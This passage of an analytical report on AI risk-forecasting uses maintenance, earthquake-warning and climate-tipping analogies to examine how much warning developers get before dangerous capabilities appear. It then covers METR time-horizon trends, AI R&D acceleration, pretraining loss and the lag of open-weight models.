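Half the interval may still be too long for a developer, because building safeguards can take longer than repairing a machine. If the shortest lead time is six months and the safeguards take four, the developer must learn of a warning within two months, so testing every three months would sometimes be too slow.

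Regular inspection also works well only if the P-F interval is reasonably consistent. If some faults give months of warning and others give almost none, no affordable schedule will catch them all. For some critical aircraft parts that give no detectable warning, the manufacturer usually sets a life limit instead, and airlines discard every part that reaches it. The limit may be as low as a third or a quarter of the average age at failure in the manufacturer's tests. Life limits work for these parts because they tend to fail at similar ages.

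### When the warning time varies

The P-F interval is the time between a detectable fault and the failure. John Moubray, who wrote a standard guide to reliability-centered maintenance, treated it as constant. Wang contrasts this with the delay-time model, which Christer first proposed in 1976 for building maintenance and in which the interval is random.

Suppose faults arise evenly over time and perfect inspections come every T months. A fault with a delay of h months can cause a failure before the next inspection only if h is less than T. It does so if it arises in the first T − h months after an inspection, and the chance of that is (T − h)/T. The share of all faults that cause a failure before an inspection finds them is therefore

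∫₀ᵀ [(T − h) / T] × f(h) dh,

where f is the probability density of the delay.

The table applies this formula to inspections every three months. The average delay is six months in every row.

| Delays between fault and failure | Share of faults that cause a failure first |
|---|---|
| Always 6 months | 0% |
| Spread evenly from 3 to 9 months | 0% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 12 months | 12.5% |
| Exponential (many short delays and a few very long ones) | 21% |

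The average delay is the same in every row, so variation alone causes the failures in the last two. The second row shows that variation causes no failures as long as no delay is shorter than the inspection interval.

A developer also has to allow for its response time, R. With delays spread evenly from 0 to 12 months, the share of late safeguards is

(R + T/2) / 12,

provided that R + T is no more than 12. For a two-month response and tests every three months, this gives 29 percent. If every delay were exactly six months, the safeguards would never be late.

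Testing every month would reduce the 29 percent to 21 percent. Continuous testing would reduce it only to 17 percent, because one delay in six is shorter than the two-month response. Keeping the three-month testing interval but responding in one month would also reduce it to 21 percent, so in this example, taking one month off the response time helps as much as taking two months off the interval.

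### When inspections miss faults

These calculations assume that an inspection finds every fault present. According to Wang, none of the case studies that used the delay-time model supported that assumption.

Suppose each inspection has a 70 percent chance of finding a fault, and every fault causes a failure six months after it becomes detectable. Inspections every six months then miss 30 percent of faults. Inspections every three months have two chances to find each fault and miss 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). If the delay before failure is instead spread evenly from 0 to 12 months, three-month inspections miss 23 percent of faults, compared with 12.5 percent if each inspection were perfect.

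A US Navy manual that Reliabilityweb describes sets the time between inspections by dividing the P-F interval by n, the number of inspections needed within it. If each inspection has a 70 percent chance of finding a fault, n has to be four to keep the chance of missing it below 1 percent, since 0.3⁴ is 0.8 percent. A six-month P-F interval then requires an inspection about every six weeks.

This calculation treats each inspection as an independent chance to find the fault. But an AI test that fails to draw out a capability because of poor prompting will probably fail again if the developer repeats it. Additional tests help much more if they use different methods or testers.

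### How often should inspections take place?

More frequent inspections cost more, so engineers compare that cost with the cost of the failures that inspections prevent. Wang describes a study of pumps at an English teaching hospital that inspected them every six months. For 105 infusion pumps, the average delay between a detectable fault and a failure was about 57 days. Staff estimated that an inspection cost £15 and a failure £2,000. On those figures, the best inspection interval was about 30 days. For another type of pump, with longer delays and a lower cost of failure, it was about 70 days.

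If faults in the infusion pumps arose evenly over time, the delay-time formula implies that about 70 percent of them would cause a failure under the six-month schedule, compared with 22 percent under the 30-day schedule. But the recommendation depends heavily on the cost of a failure, which hospital staff found extremely difficult to estimate.

The best interval can also change as a fault develops. In one airline's program for Boeing 747 engines, mechanics inspected a set of vanes for cracks and burns. If the damage was slight, they inspected the vanes again after 600 flight hours. As it grew worse, they shortened the interval to 200 hours, then 75, and finally 30. AI policies usually fix an evaluation interval in months or in growth of effective compute, but a developer could shorten it as scores approach the alert threshold, so that frequent testing is necessary only when a short delay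 is most likely to matter.

To use the model, engineers need to know how delays vary, but they rarely see a fault begin. Some researchers have asked technicians during each repair how long ago an inspection could have found the fault and how much longer the machine could have run, but technicians found these questions hard to answer. In a newer method, researchers ask for things technicians can observe, such as the number of failures and the number of faults that inspections find, and estimate the delays from those.

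AI developers have an advantage here if they keep their old models. When a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer can run new tests on earlier models to see which tests would have given a warning, and how far in advance.

### Why long earthquake warnings are rare

Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake that has already begun and send an alert ahead of the shaking, which travels more slowly than an electronic signal. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) calculated the longest warnings such a system could give if it measured every earthquake instantly and perfectly.

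A large earthquake starts out looking like a small one, so a warning system can measure how large it has become but can't tell how large it will be. Strong shaking occurs only close to an earthquake or near a very large one. It arrives almost immediately if the earthquake is close, and if the earthquake is farther away, the system can't forecast strong shaking until the earthquake has grown.

Scientists measure shaking as a percentage of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Shaking of 2 percent of g is light, and 20 percent is very strong. A warning system has to measure an earthquake for about four seconds to forecast light shaking 100 kilometers away. The main shaking takes about 29 seconds to travel that far, which leaves 25 seconds of warning. The system has to measure for about 18 seconds to forecast shaking of 10 percent of g only 65 kilometers away, and that shaking arrives less than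 a second later.

Minson and colleagues also simulated a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off the coast of northern California and spreads south toward San Francisco. This case is favorable because the earthquake begins far from the city.

| Shaking that triggers an alert in San Francisco | Warning before that level of shaking |
|---|---|
| 2% of g | 48 seconds |
| 5% of g | 33 seconds |
| 10% of g | 19 seconds |
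| 20% of g | 8 seconds |

A real system also needs time to process data and send the alert. If that takes two seconds and people need three seconds to protect themselves, the shortest useful warning is five seconds. An alert for very strong shaking would then leave only three seconds to spare.

San Francisco could get a longer warning by accepting alerts when only light shaking is forecast. But 20 seconds into the simulation, the earthquake has reached only magnitude 7, and the forecast shaking in the city is still 2 percent of g. Most earthquakes that look like this stop growing before they do any damage there, so most of these early alerts would be false alarms.

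Prospects are worse where geography is less favorable. *Investigating the potential effectiveness of earthquake early warning across Europe* considered sites where an earthquake could produce shaking of at least 10 percent of g. It found that fewer than 1 percent of these sites had a positive median lead time, though 19 percent would get some warning in the best case. A system that looked useful after one favorably located earthquake could fail in most others.

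A lower alert threshold doesn't always give more warning time either. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye. Very close to where the magnitude 7.8 earthquake began, alerts for weak, light and moderate shaking would have arrived at almost the same moment. An AI developer would have the same problem if one new model went from below the lowest alert threshold to above the capability threshold.

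### Who should accept false alarms?

Even a system that knew an earthquake's final size would make many mistakes, because the shaking at a given place is often twice or half as strong as forecast. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) used 10 million simulated earthquakes to study the effects of this variation.

Earthquake scientists considered a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20 percent of g. Sending an alert only when the forecast exceeds that level, so that damage is at least as likely as not, misses 72 percent of damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes are so common that the few with unexpectedly strong shaking outnumber the large ones that the system forecasts correctly. For the same reason, a developer that waits until a model is more likely than not to be dangerous may miss dangerous ones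 among the many models that seem just short of the threshold.

The best policy depends on r, the cost of the damage divided by the cost of the action that would prevent it. If there are m missed earthquakes and f false alarms for every correct alert, the alerts reduce the user's losses by a proportion of

[1 − (f + 1)/r] / (m + 1).

The table uses this formula to compare three alert policies for users with different values of r.

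| Send an alert if the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Savings if r = 100 | Savings if r = 5 | Savings if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |

When r is 100, the user should tolerate many false alarms. Lowering the threshold further, to a 5 percent chance of damage, raises the savings to 80 percent even though 79 percent of the alerts are false. When r is 2, the 10 percent threshold costs more than it saves.

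The pattern arises because an action that prevents all of the damage is worth taking when the chance of damage is greater than 1/r. Almost any alert justifies the effort for a person who can get under a desk in a few seconds. USGS, the US government's earthquake agency, gives other examples of low-effort responses, such as slowing trains and putting down saws or dangerous chemicals. But an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor can cost more than $250 million, so early warning may not be a good way to protect nuclear plants.

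By the same rule, a 1 percent chance of danger justifies extra AI testing that costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent, but a launch delay that costs half as much as the harm needs a 50 percent chance. A delay that would prevent a catastrophe needs a much lower chance, because the harm would far exceed the cost of the delay.

Earthquake responses are easier to match to alerts than AI safeguards in one important respect, because the cheap ones also tend to be quick. Some AI safeguards are both expensive and slow to build, so their cost is a reason to set a late alert even though they need an early one to be ready in time. A staged response, like Austin's, can ease this conflict.

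### A real warning without a useful date

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, is a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. Climate scientists worry that it has a tipping point, beyond which it would collapse and be hard to restore. A system losing stability often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. Scientists look for this "critical slowing down" in records of sea temperature.

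*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used such changes to estimate when the circulation would collapse. The 95 percent range was 2037 to 2109, assuming the model was approximately correct.

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested the Ditlevsens' method and two others on artificial data. One test used a simple system with no tipping point, but the Ditlevsens' method gave a date for its collapse every time.

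Ben-Yami and colleagues then applied the method to other records of the real ocean. Nobody has measured the AMOC directly for long enough, so researchers infer it from sea temperatures, and they have to fill gaps in the older data. Changing the temperature dataset moved the estimated date from the 2000s to the 3000s. Also changing how they inferred the AMOC moved the date beyond 4700. In some cases, almost a quarter of the estimates were infinite, meaning no collapse.

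Yet the evidence that the AMOC has become less stable remained statistically significant when researchers allowed for the same uncertainties in the data. The warning sign may be real even though the predicted collapse dates, which ranged from 2050 to never, were useless for planning. Detecting a loss of stability requires fewer assumptions than predicting the date of a collapse, which depends on future climate change and on whether a tipping point exists.

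AI developers could make the same mistake with a rising test score. Extending the trend to the capability threshold always gives a date, even if the test measures a skill that never leads to the danger. Developers can check for this by applying the forecasting method to past cases where a score rose but the predicted capability did not appear. If the method gives confident dates in those cases too, the score may still justify more testing or a safeguard that is easy to add, but developers shouldn't schedule a slow response around the date.

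Rapid change makes the timing of warnings even harder to use. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, explains that the usual warning signs depend on a system changing slowly enough to stay near its stable state. When he simulated faster change, the fluctuations clearly increased only just before the collapse, long after the system's original state had stopped being stable. Warnings about AI could come similarly late if models improve faster than researchers can gather and interpret evidence about them.

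### What AI developers lack

The hospital study had records from 140 pumps of two types, and each type had a common way of failing. Minson and colleagues analyzed 48,841 recordings from 1,875 earthquakes to check when strong shaking arrives. With data like these, researchers can estimate how often a warning will come too late. AI developers have no such record and only a few frontier models to study.

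Engineers and earthquake scientists also study processes that are much more stable than AI development. Metal fatigue and the speed of seismic waves don't change from year to year, so old data remain useful. A new training method can make old data on AI models misleading, so a precise formula for the best evaluation interval could give false confidence.

In this respect, AI developers are more like scientists who study climate tipping points. Lohmann calls human-caused climate tipping a "zero-shot" prediction problem because nobody can check the methods against earlier events of the same kind. He recommends looking for agreement among observations, theory and realistic models before treating a signal as evidence of an approaching tipping point. AI developers can compare different tests and expert judgments, but they still lack a theory to compare them with.

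Lohmann also suggests studying smaller past transitions, such as regional changes in ocean currents. Developers could similarly study harmless capabilities, recording when an early test first showed progress on each one and when a model could do the whole task. The delays between these dates would give them a first estimate of f(h), including the shortest delays, though dangerous capabilities might develop differently.

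## How far ahead can dangerous AI capabilities be seen coming?

METR has tracked one capability, software work, in models released since 2019. In March 2025, it reported that the length of tasks the best models could do was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, it put the doubling time at 3.6 months. A developer that had based its alert threshold on the seven-month figure would now get about half the warning it had planned for.

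### Measuring a model's time horizon

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience did most of them against the clock, and each model tried each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers then fitted a curve:

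chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. The chance usually reaches 80 percent when t is between a sixth and a quarter of h. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore complete 80 percent of 24-minute tasks and, on the same curve, 23 percent of eight-hour tasks.

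Finally, the researchers plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days, with a 95 percent range of 166 to 240 days. They trust this trend more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that is unusually hard for AI lowers every model's horizon together and so distorts the trend less.

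### How the pace has changed

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. The most recent estimate, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses even harder tasks. The last column shows how long the time horizon takes to quadruple at each pace.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Fourfold rise |
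|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, first tasks | 6.8 months | 13.6 months |
| Since 2023, first tasks | 5.4 months | 10.9 months |
| Since 2023, enlarged set | 4.3 months | 8.6 months |
| Since 2024, enlarged set | 2.9 months | 5.8 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

The second and third rows cover the same period and mostly the same models, so much of the difference between them comes from the choice of tasks. The November figure is within the third row's 95 percent range of 3.5 to 5.3 months, which suggests that most of the change from seven months happened before 2026.

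Outside analysts have found the recent trend in AI time horizons fairly robust. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A steady past trend doesn't guarantee a steady future, though. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of curve to METR's data. All four fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. (Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model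 practices tasks and developers reward its successes.) A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year.

The pace also depends on the kind of work. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 143 days on their own tasks and around every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Epoch AI, a research group, found a recent acceleration in three of the several measures of AI progress it examined. All three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well. Advice on making a biological weapon is much harder to check, so a developer can't assume that this danger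 is approaching as fast as software skills are improving.

### What a fourfold buffer is worth

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 40 hours, and the developer sets the alert threshold at a quarter of that, or ten hours. The safety buffer is then two doublings, which take 14 months at the old pace of one doubling every 7 months and 7.2 months at the new pace of one every 3.6 months.

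The developer tests every six months and needs a month to run and interpret the tests. If a model crosses the alert threshold just after a round of testing, the detection delay is seven months. That leaves seven months to respond at the old pace and 0.2 months, or about six days, at the new pace.

Most crossings would come at a better moment. If the safeguards take three months and the crossing is equally likely at any time between tests, the developer is never late at the old pace but is late 47 percent of the time at the new pace.

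To get back its seven months to respond without testing more often, the developer would need a buffer of 14 months, which is now almost four doublings. The alert threshold would have to drop from a quarter of the dangerous horizon to about a fifteenth, which would cause more false alarms. If the developer tested every month, the threshold would only have to drop to a little above a sixth. The developer could also test after every doubling instead of every six months, which would leave at least 2.6 months to respond at the new pace, compared with six at the old one.

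All of this assumes that the tests measure the horizon correctly. In a March review of its own method, METR (2026) found that the mix of tasks alone often makes a horizon estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. If the tests show half the true horizon, the alert comes one doubling late, which uses up half the buffer.

Fifty percent may also be the wrong success rate to worry about. Karnofsky's example treated a 10 percent chance of success as substantial. On the curve described above, a model has a 10 percent chance at a 40-hour task when its horizon is only about three hours, so it would reach that level of danger well before the ten-hour alert threshold. A model that averages 10 percent on long tasks might also succeed at a few of them every time. METR's method page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third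 of the tasks close to its own horizon and always failed at another third.

### Faster research at Anthropic

AI that speeds up AI research can shorten every lead time at once. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff to assess how far this had gone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

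A buffer that lasted 12 months at the earlier pace would now last about six months, or between four and nine across METR's whole range. A developer shouldn't also halve the 3.6-month doubling time, because that figure already includes much of the same acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who look only at released models could still argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. The acceleration is plain once unreleased models are included. People who forecast from public data therefore have their own delay in detecting acceleration.

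There was some warning of the acceleration. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that its argument left out the possibility of a substantial speed-up in AI research. METR also considered a staff survey used in the report weak evidence, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Six months later, METR estimated the speed-up at about twofold, and Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

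If AI's contribution keeps growing, large buffers will lose more time than small ones. Suppose each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. Two doublings then take 6.8 months instead of 7.2, and four take 12.4 instead of 14.4. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, but the details of that analysis are redacted.

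### Have forecasters expected too little?

One way to judge how uncertain lead times are is to check how accurate recent forecasts were. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 percent by September.

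Specialists made similar mistakes in forecasting the measures in this section. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and predicted that models would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. By November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. If that figure doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027, well before the predicted range. The comparison is rough because the newer tasks are different.

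Research acceleration surprised people too. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's assessment of one company led Lifland and colleagues to move their forecasts forward by a year or more. They all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Before the assessment, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50 percent chance of its arrival before 2029.

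Some errors went the other way. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Forecasters can also overcorrect, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra's experience suggests. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance of it being below about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, only a little above Cotra's original guess.

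Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 mostly underestimated AI progress, and so gave too little warning. They are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many missed the same rapid gains from reinforcement learning and from AI's help with research. If progress slowed, they could all be wrong in the other direction. They also concern test scores, revenue and research, and nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of dangerous capabilities.

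Even so, a developer should consider what happens if its own forecasts have the same bias, which raises the risk of being late most when the developer is confident in its forecast. In the earlier newsvendor example, the median lead time was 12 months and the developer accepted a 5 percent chance of being late. If the true median is eight months, the developer with the narrow spread (σ = 0.3), which planned to finish in 7.3 months, has a 38 percent chance of being late. The one with the wide spread (σ = 0.9), which planned to finish in 2.7 months, has a 12 percent chance.

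### Why a test score is an imperfect clock

A developer could know exactly how fast its models were improving in general and still misjudge when a particular danger would arrive.

Steady improvement can produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task 0.5 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it completes the task 8 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 60 percent of the time. A developer that tested only the whole task would see almost no success and then a sudden rise, while tests of single steps would show the earlier improvement. In real tasks, mistakes matter less when a model can notice them and recover, but models have improved at that too. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts and found that GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action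 in 12 of 31 cases, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from puzzles that people can solve, rose abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored below 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. A developer that tested every six months would have run only one round of tests between those dates.

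Equal increases on a capability scale can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety buffer that falls in an easy stretch will run out sooner than the average doubling time implies.

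The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores shows how much a test result depends on the software around the model. METR saw a smaller effect when it moved to a new testing system, which lowered GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. At the current pace of progress, a difference of that size equals about two months. Criminals or customers who find a better setup than the developer's can therefore use a capability that the developer thinks is still months away. More training after a test can also give a model a capability sooner than the developer expects.

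Tests also lose precision as models approach the hardest tasks in them. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 95 percent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace, while the buffer in the example was only two doublings. Small choices about which tasks to include also change the estimate a lot at this level. METR's estimate for the model was about 12 hours with all the tasks but just over seven without those whose text is public. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Adding harder tasks helps, but it is expensive because someone has to find out how long people take to do them. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its enlarged set and had to estimate the others.

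The weakest step in the forecast is inferring real danger from a high score. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which few real projects have. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks requiring judgment that METR added in November. In one, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

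*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. A model's horizon also depends on whose working times it is measured against. On some of METR's own programming work, contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so the same model has a much longer horizon when measured by the contractors' times.

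These gaps suggest that a danger could come later than the scores imply, but this may not hold for every threat. A cyberattack can consist of well-defined steps with an obvious sign of success, like METR's tasks. An attacker may also get many tries and need only one success, whereas a company that uses AI for its own research needs it to be reliable. For this kind of threat, the test score could be more accurate than Naam's figures.

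### Is pretraining loss a better measure?

A developer might get an earlier and steadier sign from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts (perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale). The loss doesn't max out as test scores can, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training begin.

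In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that surprising new capabilities come mainly from this kind of progress, and expected more of them when OpenAI's loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki didn't know what they would be, and developers might not be testing for them yet. A developer could use such a forecast to decide when to look for new dangers, but not which safeguards to build. There would also be little time to look, because the loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in six or seven weeks at the new pace, compared with 11 months at the old one.

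Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds afterward. The table gives some of the figures behind this objection, taken from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article. The last column is Anthropic's index of general capability.

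| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Someone watching only the loss would have had no warning of that improvement and expected GPT-4.5 to be the strongest of the four. Similarly, the index rose from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, although their losses were nearly equal.

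Kaplan's other two objections apply if developers agree to limit how low their models' loss can go, as Pachocki proposed. They could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test, and they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of the first problem in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be high despite its capabilities.

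Comparing companies is difficult even if nobody cheats. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Each token is then easier to predict, which lowers the loss per token. Both companies also measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two loss curves fall but not their levels.

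Within one company, these problems are smaller, and loss could work as a first-stage alert. After an unusually large drop during pretraining, the developer would run its next round of tests earlier and include skills it had not tested before. The drop would not show when a particular skill will appear. In the small-model experiments described earlier, researchers did predict this, but only for skills whose internal precursors they already understood. Kaplan would instead track several measures together: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

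## How long after an AI capability appears does harm follow?

Before anyone uses a dangerous AI capability to do harm, it usually has to spread beyond one company, and some of the people who get it have to learn to misuse it. Even a perfect forecast of when a model will gain the capability would therefore not show when harm will follow. Cyberattacks are the best case to study because much of this spread and learning happened within a few months in 2026, and researchers measured parts of it.

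### The steps from capability to harm

The interval has five steps:

1. One developer has a model with the capability.
2. Other developers match it.
3. The capability becomes cheap, or appears in an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.
4. People learn to misuse it.
5. Harm occurs.

Some routes are shorter. A thief who steals the first model's weights or a customer who finds a jailbreak skips the second and third steps.

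The third step is hard to reverse. People can use a closed model only through services run by its developer or the developer's partners, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, and they can prepare. They could help power and water companies improve their security, for example, or screen orders for DNA and stockpile protective equipment. (A developer's safety buffer is a distance in capability, but an adaptation buffer is a length of time.)

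The buffer is temporary because matching a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper, even as the cost of training the best model rises. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large stockpiles, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. Toner therefore opposes trying to restrict a capability forever and favors short delays that give defenders time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier made a similar case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

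Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the day when the capability becomes widely available, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting that day sooner, since preparation can start as soon as the forecast is clear.

Toner accepts that the buffer may still be too short. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly made publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. The argument also doesn't cover a model that acts against its own developer, because that danger doesn't depend on the capability spreading.

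### How far behind are open models?

Researchers have measured one part of the buffer fairly well, the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in mid-2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind.

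| Type of test | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4–5 months |
| Simulated attacks on a network | AISI | Almost 7 months |
| Index of hacking tests | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Index of general capability | Epoch AI | 4 months |

How far open models lag behind closed ones in general capability depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's four-month figure is the time until an open model is no longer clearly worse than the closed one. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

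The choice of test matters too. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that in Z.ai's comparison, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym (84.5 percent against 83.8) but far lower on ExploitBench (54.4 against 78.0), which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI suspects that top models have almost reached the highest possible score on CyberGym, so the near-tie there is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable.

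Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may work harder to raise their public scores. It also notes that developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. A capability may therefore exist for longer before open models match it than the lag implies, but outsiders can use the extra time only if the developer tells them about the capability.

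Open models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for the closed model Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make more than 40 times as many attempts with the open model.

These lags are the time defenders have to prepare. If a hospital needed nine months to replace its old software and started when the closed model came out, it would finish too late by every estimate in the table.

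### The cyberattacks of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected organizations so they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar.

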